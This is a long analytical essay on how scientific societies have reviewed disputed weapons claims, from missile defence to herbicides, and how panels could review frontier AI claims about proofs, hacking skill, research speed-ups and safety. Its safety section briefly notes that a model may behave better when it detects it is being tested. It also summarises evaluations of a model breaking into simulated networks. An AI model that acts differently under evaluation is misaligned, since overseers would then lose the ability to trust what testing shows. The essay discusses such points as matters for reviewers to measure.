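Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2022 panel included several scientists known for supporting arms control. Grego is now research director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' Global Security Program, and the reissue lists that group next to her name on its first page. Philip Coyle belonged to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Anonymous writers on LLNL The True Story complained of a political agenda and said the panel lacked people who knew missiles, rockets or spacecraft.

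The complaint about expertise is mostly wrong. Biographies from the American Physical Society show that David Barton was an authority on missile-tracking radar, Alec Gallimore works on spacecraft propulsion, and William Priedhorsky of Los Alamos has worked on space hardware. Coyle had run the Pentagon's testing office, and Cynthia Nitta works on nuclear weapons at Livermore.

The political complaint has more merit. A co-chair from the Union of Concerned Scientists gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the panel, however good her work is. But her affiliation doesn't explain the error, since Garwin had long-standing links to the same organisation. If the aim is to catch mistakes, I would worry more that Lamb, Barton and Priedhorsky had all served on the 2003 panel, so they were partly reviewing a question they had already answered.

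### Working without secrets

Unlike the 1987 panel, the 2003 group used only unclassified material, so the journal could print the *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* in full. The 2022 report and its reissue also relied on public sources. Working without classified information spared the society a fight over deletions, but the 2003 study still took at least as long as the 1987 panel had needed from its first meeting to publication, including its security review.

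It also revived an objection that the 1987 panel's access to classified information had largely answered. Missile Defense Agency officials have long argued that outside studies use data that are old and, because of secrecy, inaccurate. Lamb replied that his panel had all the information anyone needed for general questions of technology and policy. He said it had also drawn on the National Academies' 2012 study, which was written with access to classified information, and on audits by the government's testers and accountants.

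His answer is convincing for the boost phase, where the result depends mostly on burn times, speeds and distances that outsiders can estimate. It is weaker for midcourse defence, where much depends on how well particular radars recognise particular decoys. The National Academies' assurance was also ten years old by 2022. But access to classified information can delay publication. In 2010 Congress ordered a study of the decoy problem from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, and the public waited seven years for an unclassified summary.

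The 2022 error was in an open calculation, so secret data would not have prevented it. Publishing the calculation allowed Garwin and Postol to find the error. For the reissue, the panel took its boost-phase results from a separate 2024 paper by Wells and added a technical supplement, which gives critics more to check.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence in January 2025, a month before the reissue. The programme, now called Golden Dome, aims to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones, partly with interceptors in orbit. Lamb and colleagues had deliberately left out Russia and China, so the government's plans had again gone beyond what the society had studied. Their figures can't simply be multiplied to fit the larger threat, because missiles spread across a big country would be within range of different interceptors. But they show how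 large a fleet of orbiting interceptors would be needed against even ten North Korean missiles.

Supporters of space-based interceptors can point to far cheaper launches, which lower the cost of a fleet but not the number of interceptors it needs. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, anticipated their argument in 2022 and replied that "the physics is still the same". Lamb and colleagues put the initial cost of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion, using the National Academies' 2012 prices. At roughly the cost per tonne of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, the same fleet would cost about $10 billion, but the panel doubted that the Pentagon could buy at commercial prices or accept commercial reliability.

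Even at those prices, the attacker would have the advantage. Each additional Hwasong-15 in a salvo would require about 550 more interceptors, costing roughly $1 billion, while the panel estimated that the missile itself would cost about $20 million.

Another argument for a national shield is Israel's success against shorter-range weapons. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own, and Lamb and colleagues estimated that the defenders intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest. That was a good result against conventional warheads, but a defence with an independent 80% chance of stopping each of ten nuclear warheads would stop all ten only about 11% of the time.

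Supporters of missile defence have a better case when they don't promise complete protection. Under the Pentagon's 2022 Missile Defense Review, defences were meant to make an attacker doubt that a small strike would succeed, and to limit the damage if deterrence failed. A defence that stops only some missiles might do both. Lamb and colleagues acknowledged benefits of this kind and placed them outside the scope of their study, yet they also wrote that the drawbacks of the current midcourse programme "outweigh its potential benefits". The 2003 panel had refused to make that sort of judgement. Readers who value a partial defence have little reason to accept it from Lamb and colleagues, who chose not to weigh what such a defence might be worth.

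## How have other learned and professional societies judged disputed weapons?

The physicists' panels judged hardware, even when they strayed into policy. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) instead judged scientists who had given Congress very different numbers about the same missiles. ORSA's members applied mathematics to practical decisions, such as where to search for submarines.

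### A society grades the witnesses

In 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted to build Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system to protect the silos of the Minuteman, the country's main land-based missile. The Senate let him go ahead that August by 51 votes to 50. Three months later the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), asked the society to examine the professional conduct of his opponents in the debate, who were not members. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), Wohlstetter had supplied most of the outside argument for Safeguard.

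The society appointed a committee of six, which worked from testimony, articles and letters and had no power to summon anyone. Three of the accused, George Rathjens, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg of MIT, refused to take part. The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. Hardly anyone disliked its guidelines for analysts, which ran to about ten pages, but its appendix, a 63-page critique of the debate, caused an uproar.

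The best-known dispute was over how many of the 1,000 Minutemen would survive an attack by about 500 large Soviet SS-9 missiles. Rathjens had estimated 25% and Wohlstetter 5%. The Harvard biochemist Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, pointed out that high-school mathematics was enough for either answer. If *r* is the chance that a missile works, *k* the chance that a working warhead destroys its silo, and *n* the number of warheads aimed at the silo, then

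chance that a silo survives = (1 − *r* × *k*)ⁿ

With three warheads on each SS-9, the Soviet Union would have 1,500 warheads, enough to aim two at each of half the silos and one at each of the rest. The table below uses a reliability of 80% throughout. Apart from the 95% figure, which Doty attributed to Wohlstetter, the values for reliability and accuracy are illustrative. "Reprogramming" means firing reserve missiles at the targets of missiles that failed.

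| Warheads per SS-9 | Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Reprogramming | Minutemen surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 15% |
| 3 | 80% | No | 24% |
| 6 | 80% | No | 5% |

Two competent people could therefore reach 5% and 25% without either making an arithmetic error. Opponents of Safeguard thought the dispute depended mainly on reprogramming, which would have required the Soviet Union to detect its failed missiles and retarget others within seconds. Two analysts who defended the ORSA report, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, answered that Wohlstetter had reached nearly the same result without assuming reprogramming, by giving each SS-9 more and smaller warheads. The last row shows how that could happen. The two sides really disagreed about what the Soviet Union would build, which neither could calculate. Davis and Schilling were still trying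 to reconstruct the numbers in 1973, in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*.

The committee praised Wohlstetter for his thorough preparation and severely criticised Rathjens for small errors and for bias in his assumptions. Some of its complaints were petty. Rathjens had said that he based his estimate on a Pentagon chart and some data from 1967, and the committee objected that this "cannot be supported mathematically", because either source alone would have been enough. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long account of the debate, agreed that Rathjens had originally overstated how safe the Minutemen were. But Rathjens had publicly backed away from that claim two months before the Senate vote, which the committee did not mention.

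Other findings were more serious. Hoeber and McGarvey cited a paper in which the three MIT scientists charged the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman, although the system also served other purposes. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, insisted that nobody had shown any of the committee's findings to be wrong.

### Did ORSA take sides?

ORSA's committee looked mainly at whether Minuteman was in danger, where Safeguard's supporters had concentrated their case, and mostly ignored whether Safeguard would help, where the opponents were strongest. That choice could make its review unfair even if every detail was right. Doty thought the system would be useful only if the Soviet Union had close to 500 SS-9s. With far fewer, enough Minutemen would survive anyway, and with more, the attack would overwhelm the defence. Richard Garwin, who later challenged the APS's boost-phase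 calculations, made the same argument in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters in ORSA's journal. He wrote that if the useful range was only 10% wide, the Soviets would struggle to land in it even if they tried.

Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, replied that reviewing every aspect of American defence would have been far beyond the committee's means. That is a fair reason for a narrow charter, but a less convincing one for ruling on the witnesses' conduct from a small part of what they had said.

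The committee also set different standards of proof for the two sides. It allowed Wohlstetter to assume reprogramming because the technique was feasible, though he did not claim that either country had it. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who opposed Safeguard, doubted that the Soviets could hold the Minutemen in their silos by exploding submarine-launched warheads overhead. The committee told such doubters that they "must treat all reasonable tactics that might lead to pin-down" and show that each would fail. In its closing pages, it made it a general rule that supporters of an ABM system had to find one reasonable future in which the system was desirable, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in all of them. Stanley La Vallee, a reader who otherwise liked the report, compared this to licensing a drug because it helps one patient.

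This asymmetry is better evidence of bias than Wohlstetter's membership or anyone's supposed motives. But the committee did spend just under two pages faulting the administration for avoiding the basic question of how easily an enemy could counter the defence.

### Did it exceed its role?

Five of the thirteen members of ORSA's governing council objected to the society's "quasi-judicial function of investigating and reporting on professional behavior of individuals". The committee had judged the testimony by guidelines it wrote after the testimony was given, and it had no agreed rules of procedure. The council voted eight to five to release the report. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which sympathised with the accused, two of the eight had helped to draft it. Without their votes, the motion would still have passed by six to five.

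The society did give the accused some protection. Miser pointed out that it had invited the MIT scientists to participate, sent drafts to the people it criticised four months before publication and offered to print their replies. But Doty wrote that Panofsky had heard nothing about the investigation until the report reached him.

Paul Gottfried, another reader, made the best case for the inquiry. He argued that experts who rely on their professional reputations before Congress take on professional obligations, and that nobody referees a hearing or a newspaper. If nobody from the profession checks such testimony, perhaps nobody will. This is a good argument for a society to check the calculations, which it can do without anyone's consent or membership and without judging whether the person who did them behaved properly.

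The inquiry came too late to affect the 1969 vote, but Safeguard's supporters soon used it. Senator Henry Jackson put the whole critique in the Congressional Record on 4 October 1971. Nine days later Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to ORSA's president, Robert Machol, that he had discussed the report with the President and that the society had "performed a magnificent service". Rumsfeld was disappointed that the weekly magazines had paid it so little attention, and he suggested follow-up work.

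Philip Morse, ORSA's first president and the incoming president of the APS, dissociated himself from the report and threatened to leave if most members approved of it. Among the well-informed people Doty knew, all but one liked the report if they had supported the ABM and did not if they had opposed it, which suggests that it did little to settle the dispute. Edie promised that the council would not start another investigation until the society had decided on a policy. Looking back in 1982 in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, Machol still thought the original debate had been beneficial, because it aired the technical arguments fully in public for the first time.

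Panofsky and Herbert York, who had protested in the Washington Post against the inquiry, sat on the committee that checked the 1987 APS study. They knew firsthand how badly a society's review could go if it judged the participants.

### Collecting evidence in Vietnam

When the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general society with about 120,000 members, took up the use of herbicides in the Vietnam War, much of the evidence it needed did not exist. American aircraft had been spraying herbicides over South Vietnam since the early 1960s to strip the forests that hid enemy troops and to destroy crops. Scientists in the AAAS pressed the Pentagon to study the effects. The Pentagon paid the Midwest Research Institute to review the literature, but the review left many questions open because nobody had collected the data. In December 1969 the AAAS appointed Matthew Meselson,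 a molecular biologist at Harvard, to lead its own Herbicide Assessment Commission.

Meselson went to Vietnam in August 1970 with the botanist Arthur Westing, the surgeon John Constable and Robert Cook, a graduate student, as The Harvard Crimson's *Herbicides in Vietnam* reported. The Pentagon would not give them its detailed records of where and when aircraft had sprayed. Officials in Saigon were more helpful, and in a letter to Ambassador Ellsworth Bunker that November, the AAAS Herbicide Assessment Commission (1970) thanked the embassy for its "generous assistance". The team flew over sprayed areas, inspected forests and fields on the ground, collected samples to test for herbicide residues and looked through hospital records.

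Without the spraying records, the commission often could not match a dead forest to a dose and a date. The missing records mattered much less for large, visible damage than for disease. The commission found that spraying had killed great stretches of coastal mangrove, with little sign of recovery, and that the destruction of crops had mainly hurt civilians. Its evidence on birth defects was suggestive at best, because wartime hospital records were incomplete and patients had moved.

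The press dropped some of this caution. The Crimson's *DOD Reconsiders Defoliants After Meselson Report* said the spraying had denuded a seventh of the country. That figure is probably closer to the area sprayed than to the area stripped bare, since a single spraying did not kill every forest.

The commission presented its results at the AAAS meeting in Chicago on 29 December 1970. In *Herbicide or Genocide*, written for a radical science magazine, Newman (1971) complained that the panellists "genially discussed" the destruction of life. Some of the war's opponents saw a careful technical report as itself a moral failure. But the commission's tone made it harder for officials to dismiss the findings as protest.

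The commission very likely hastened the end of herbicide spraying in Vietnam, since officials in Saigon knew its findings before the public did, but the government had already begun to cut back. It had suspended use of Agent Orange in April, after experiments linked one of the herbicide's ingredients to birth defects in laboratory animals. Three days before the meeting, the White House announced that it would phase out herbicide operations in Vietnam. Congress had ordered a much larger study from the National Academy of Sciences in October, before the commission reported, although the Crimson credited Meselson's study with prompting the Pentagon to commission it.

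Its own final report took longer. The Crimson expected a book in the spring of 1971, but *Advice and Dissent* (2019) describes Meselson still trying to assemble it. A background paper, Meselson, Westing and Constable's *Background Material Relevant to Presentations at the 1970 Annual Meeting* (1971), appeared in the Congressional Record in March 1972.

The herbicides' health effects took decades to assess. Dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant of Agent Orange, was hard to measure at the concentrations that mattered, and Meselson's laboratory helped develop a method sensitive enough to find it in Vietnamese fish. The National Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994) was still reviewing the controversy more than twenty years after the commission's trip. Its committee found sufficient evidence linking herbicides to a few diseases, including non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, but inadequate evidence for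 many others.

### How dangerous is depleted uranium?

Britain's national academy of science, the Royal Society, faced the same gap in the data thirty years later when it studied depleted uranium, and tried to fill it with calculations. Depleted uranium is the uranium left after a plant has extracted most of the more radioactive uranium-235. Its high density makes it good at piercing armour, and it burns on impact, filling the air with fine dust. American and British forces fired about 340 tonnes of it in the 1991 Gulf War, and American aircraft used much smaller amounts in the Balkans. By early 2001 newspapers were linking it to leukaemia among soldiers who had served in the Balkans.

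The society started its own inquiry under the biologist Brian Spratt. It published *The Health Hazards of Depleted Uranium Munitions* in two parts, one on radiation in May 2001 and one on chemical poisoning and the environment in March 2002. The group had very few measurements from exposed soldiers and relied mostly on firing tests, studies of uranium workers and models of how dust moves through the body.

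Spratt's group divided people by how they were exposed to the dust. The most heavily exposed were soldiers who were inside a vehicle when a uranium round struck it, or who climbed in straight afterwards to rescue the crew. People who worked in wrecked vehicles later were the next most exposed, followed by the much larger number who were downwind or entered a wreck briefly. The group made central and worst-case estimates of how much people in each category would inhale. For a soldier in the most exposed category, these were about 250 milligrams and 5,000 milligrams.

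Even in the worst case, the group thought it unlikely that a soldier's lifetime risk of dying from lung cancer would more than double. The added risk of leukaemia was too small to observe. Even if the estimates for the many soldiers with slight exposure were a hundred times too low, a study of 10,000 of them over fifty years would probably detect no extra deaths from cancer. The group was more worried about kidney damage. A few survivors of a direct hit might take in enough uranium for their kidneys to fail within days.

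The twentyfold difference between the two estimates reflects how little anyone had measured. To fill the gaps, the society advised the government to test the most heavily exposed veterans and collect better data on the dust inside struck vehicles. It also recommended removing uranium fragments and contaminated soil where children might play, and sampling water and milk for years afterwards. Britain later offered urine tests to veterans, and an independent board found no depleted uranium in the several hundred it tested. This is reassuring about most veterans, but the group tested may have included few people from struck vehicles, and a test years later can miss a modest exposure.

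The society had found that depleted uranium posed little danger to most people but might pose a great deal to a few. That finding was of little use to either side of the public argument, and the society's range of estimates was easy to quote selectively. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the society objected that the Pentagon had cited its work as if it showed that depleted uranium was safe. It also asked the coalition to disclose where coalition forces had fired the weapons.

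### Could anyone trust the software?

Missile defence also divided computer professionals, but the profession's main societies never produced a report like the APS's. In June 1985 SDIO hired the software engineer David Parnas at $1,000 a day to advise on the computers that would run a battle. He resigned within weeks and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

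Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the program, which one official panel had expected to need 6 to 10 million lines of code. He did not claim that it was impossible to write. An engineer who tests a bridge under a light load and a heavy one can assume that it will hold the loads in between. Engineers cannot make the same assumption about software, because one wrong symbol can completely change what a program does. They also cannot test every case. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations, which would take some 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

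Programmers normally release software and then fix the errors that users find. SDI's software would first face realistic conditions in a nuclear war, with only minutes to find and repair a fault. Mathematical proof would not solve this problem either, because it shows only that a program meets its specification, and the Soviet Union would try to act in ways the specification did not cover.

The rest of the advisers, known as the Eastport Study Group, replied in December 1985. They agreed that SDIO's contractors had treated software as an afterthought, and that a tightly centralised design would be very hard to build and test. But they thought the software was feasible if designers chose an architecture that made it easier. Small groups of weapons could fight almost independently, so one failure would not spread, and engineers could test the groups separately and simulate the rest.

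This was a good answer to the problem of size. Parnas objected that the groups would still need to share information to fight well, so much of the complexity would come back. If ten stations each pick one of ten missiles at random, the chance that all ten overlook a particular missile is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The stations can avoid picking the same targets by communicating, but then they are no longer independent. The United States could also build more stations and accept the duplication, which would make the software simpler and the satellites more expensive.

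The Eastport group had a weaker answer to the question of whether the software could be trusted. Simulations test a program only against attacks its designers have imagined. SDI's supporters cited the telephone network as a model of reliability, but millions of people tested that network every day.

How much trust a defence needs depends on its purpose. If the United States meant to give up its own missiles and rely on the shield, Parnas's argument was close to decisive. But a defence meant only to make an attacker unsure of success could tolerate software that might fail. Parnas and the Eastport group were partly judging different systems, as the physicists had been.

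The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could have tried to settle this dispute, but neither seems to have appointed a panel to weigh the two cases. Neither took a position on whether the software was feasible. The ACM's council did resolve in October 1984 that computer systems can and do fail, and it named weapons among those whose failure would endanger the public. The ACM also sponsored an online forum on such risks from August 1985 and reprinted Parnas's essays in its main magazine that December. The IEEE gave the argument space in its publications and meetings.

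They had some excuse. The physicists could compare a laser's brightness with the brightness a weapon needed, but computer scientists had no comparable measure of trustworthiness. Many academic computer scientists also depended on military money, though so did many physicists. The ACM and the IEEE avoided ORSA's mistake of judging individuals' conduct, but they left outsiders to choose between Parnas and a panel that SDIO had appointed. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment eventually supplied the review that the societies had not. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), it judged that there was "a significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war.

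### The four cases compared

| Society and subject | Object judged | Access | Independence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA, Safeguard testimony | Conduct of named witnesses | Public record; three of the main targets refused to take part | Weak: a party to the dispute, and a member, requested it and suggested the issues | None on the 1969 vote; the White House praised it and the society split |
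| AAAS, herbicides | Effects of a weapon in use | Field visits with local official help, but no detailed spraying records | Strong: the society chose and sent the team | Probably hastened the end of spraying |
| Royal Society, depleted uranium | Health risks to soldiers and civilians | Firing tests, worker studies and models; few battlefield measurements | Strong: the society began it unasked, though it receives public money | Informed testing of veterans; the Pentagon quoted it selectively |
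| ACM and IEEE, SDI software | Nothing, as societies | Individuals argued from general principles; SDIO briefed its own advisers | Neither society took a side | A public debate, with the assessment left to Congress's analysts |

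## Which claims about frontier AI could be reviewed in the same way?

The 1987 panel compared the performance a beam weapon would need with the best that laboratory devices had achieved. Reviewers could make the same kind of comparison for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the method suits some kinds of claims by AI companies much better than others.

| Claim | Can a panel fix the requirement in advance? | What the panel would need to see |
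|---|---|---|
| A model produced a result, such as a proof | Yes, often exactly | The result, a precise statement of the problem, the earlier work it uses and the help humans gave |
| A model has a skill, such as hacking | Yes, once someone says what the skill is for | The released version, test questions the model has not met, every attempt and its cost |
| A model is safe in some respect | Only after someone chooses a tolerable failure rate | The safeguards, the full test records and permission to attack the model |
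| Models will reach some level by a certain date | Yes, but nobody can check the outcome until then | The data behind the trend and the forecaster's earlier predictions |

### A proof that needed a harder test

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. Physicists use the theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. Proving this is half of a problem that carries a $1 million prize.

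Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five physicists could read the proof at first. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group, and Arthur Jaffe, another member, had helped write the official statement of the problem. According to 字母榜 (2026), in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*, OpenAI assigned a similar team to each of three discoveries. Each team was to understand, verify and explain the proof, check what it drew from earlier work and decide how to release it.

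OpenAI had supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question for reviewers is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

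It is easy to get a formal statement subtly wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. If a programmer writes "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

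The Yang–Mills committee found a problem of this kind. OpenAI offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. In the terms of the 1987 study, OpenAI had supplied both the performance and the requirement, and had set the requirement too low. If the committee had only run the computer check, it would have approved a valid proof of a weaker claim than the one OpenAI had announced.

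The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. This affects what the proof shows about AI, though not whether the theorem is true. Completing a construction that mathematicians had largely built is different from inventing one, and a panel can only tell which the model did by reading the older papers. It would also help to know what instructions the model received and how many problems it failed to solve. An advisory group of mathematicians asked OpenAI for details of how it gets its results, according to *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog.

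Many mathematicians objected to the secrecy, and by early November they were pressing the committee to publish, as Lausson (2026) described in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The committee had affirmed the Lean proof by 12 November, but Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, noted that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed. It still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, because readers would then get the proof together with an account of what it established. But it had concluded that a group should not set the delay it applies, and it wanted a professional society to host a discussion of the policy.

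In the same month, volunteers openly checked a second proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been found with Anthropic's model Claude. They certified it within a day of its release, after dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code (Linford 2026, *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*). The Yang–Mills committee took 17 days to affirm its Lean proof. The volunteers had a somewhat easier task, because the Riemann hypothesis already had an accepted statement in Lean, while the physicists had to work out what theirs should contain. But that work didn't require secrecy, and outsiders might have noticed the weak theorem sooner.

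A panel also has to say which version of a proof it has checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can be proved in Lean even if the written proof contains a mistake. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a proof becomes shared knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. That standard is reasonable for judging what mathematicians have learned, but too strict for judging whether a theorem is true, which a computer can check before anyone understands why.

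### Measuring a hacker from outside

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that the company was advertising a powerful model "but you can't evaluate it yourself".

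In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to judge the claim from public evidence alone. The group treated finding a weakness and exploiting it as separate skills because the evidence for the two was very different.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted the scores of successive models against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between two strong models.

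The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less conclusive, though the figures were more dramatic. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These increases don't show how much better the new model was, because companies may also have searched more after Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that much of its advantage might lie in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

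To settle this, a panel would run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget and count the confirmed flaws. The panel would need access to both models, but not a theory of AI.

The choice of baseline also matters. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the jump did not break the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because Epoch asked whether the model came earlier than past progress would predict, while thezvi was explaining why it came when it did. A government deciding how fast to patch its computers needs Epoch's answer, and someone predicting the next model may need thezvi's explanation.

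### What access added

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, could test Claude Mythos Preview directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

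AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, and captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The usual gap calculation would mislead here. A laser with 22/32 of the power it needs may never destroy its target, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

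1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

This assumes that nobody notices the first nine attempts. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. A panel would therefore have to specify the defences and the number of attempts before it could say how far a model falls short.

With access, AISI could choose its own tests, set the budget, count the failures and see where the model got stuck. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Epoch had to read some of AISI's scores off published charts, and it could not use later results from the industrial simulation because AISI had not published an average.

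But access didn't ensure that AISI was testing the right model. Its first results were evidently for the early version. When AISI tested a newer one, it captured the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 on the company network is weak evidence, since if the two models were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. Completing the industrial simulation is stronger evidence, because no earlier model had done it. It was Epoch, which had no access, that explained the confusion over versions and asked how much of the rise in discoveries came from money.

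### A year's work in three weeks

Companies also publish claims about how much AI speeds up their own research. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said in a statement quoted by Epoch AI that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. In this testing, a company's own experts attack its systems to find weak points.

A year is 52 weeks, so the requirement is a speed-up of at least 52 ÷ 3, or about 17 times. The quoted evidence consists of the two durations, which don't show how many people's work the year represents, so a panel would have to ask that first. Suppose ten people worked with the models for the three weeks, which is 30 person-weeks. If the year is one tester's work, the gain per person is 52 ÷ 30, or about 1.7 times. If it is a year's work by all ten, the gain is about 17 times.

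The panel would also want to know how many serious, confirmed weaknesses each method found, how much the computing cost and what an older model would have found for the same money. The statement covers models from several companies, including OpenAI, so it can't show that any one of them was responsible.

Even a true figure of 17 would apply to only one stage of the work. If that stage used to take a fraction *f* of the total time, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

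overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

With *s* = 17, the whole job goes 1.3 times as fast if the stage originally took a quarter of the time, 1.9 times as fast if it took half, and 6.5 times as fast if it took nine-tenths. For the whole job to go twice as fast, the stage must have taken at least 53% of the time.

This matters even more when an AI developer says that its models are speeding up AI research, because faster research could produce better models, which could speed up the research again. Besides writing code, researchers choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. If a developer said that AI had doubled its pace of research and offered faster coding as evidence, a panel could use the formula to work out how much of the research time coding must have taken. It could then ask for records to check that figure, though its conclusions would depend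 on which records it saw.

| Evidence the company provides | Strongest conclusion a panel could support |
|---|---|
| A statement or a staff survey | Employees believe that AI makes them faster |
| Counts of finished tasks, with their quality and cost | Certain tasks now take less time or money |
| Records of whole projects before and after | Projects finish sooner, though new staff or more computers may be the reason |
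| Projects assigned at random to teams with and without the model, with equal computing | The model itself speeds up projects like these by a measured amount |

A company could run the randomized trial in a few months, but half of its teams would have to give up their best tool. Competitive firms may refuse. If they do, a panel should report the weaker conclusion instead of guessing at the stronger one.

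### Safety and forecasts

A company that calls a model safe usually means that some bad outcome will be rare. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3 ÷ *p* tests without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is roughly 30,000 tests.

The calculation is easy, but someone has to choose the acceptable failure rate, such as 1 in 10,000. A rate that is tolerable for bad cooking advice is intolerable for instructions on making a pathogen, and a panel of computer scientists has no special authority to set the limit. The panel could avoid the choice by reporting how much evidence each of several failure rates would require.

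Parnas had pointed out a worse difficulty with missile-defence software, and it applies here too. The tests cover only requests like the ones the testers thought of, while an attacker will look for others. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A panel can prove that a safeguard fails by defeating it once, and can report how long skilled people needed, but it can't prove that no way around the safeguard exists. A favourable review would deserve more suspicion for this kind of claim than for the other three, particularly if the company had limited what the reviewers could try.

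Forecasts are easier to state precisely, but the evidence for them can change quickly. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, by how long the task would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed earlier projections.

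Over 21 months, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 6 and the second by about 22. A panel could usefully publish both figures, the data behind them and the forecaster's past record, but it would have no good reason to choose one date.

### Eight months against twenty-one

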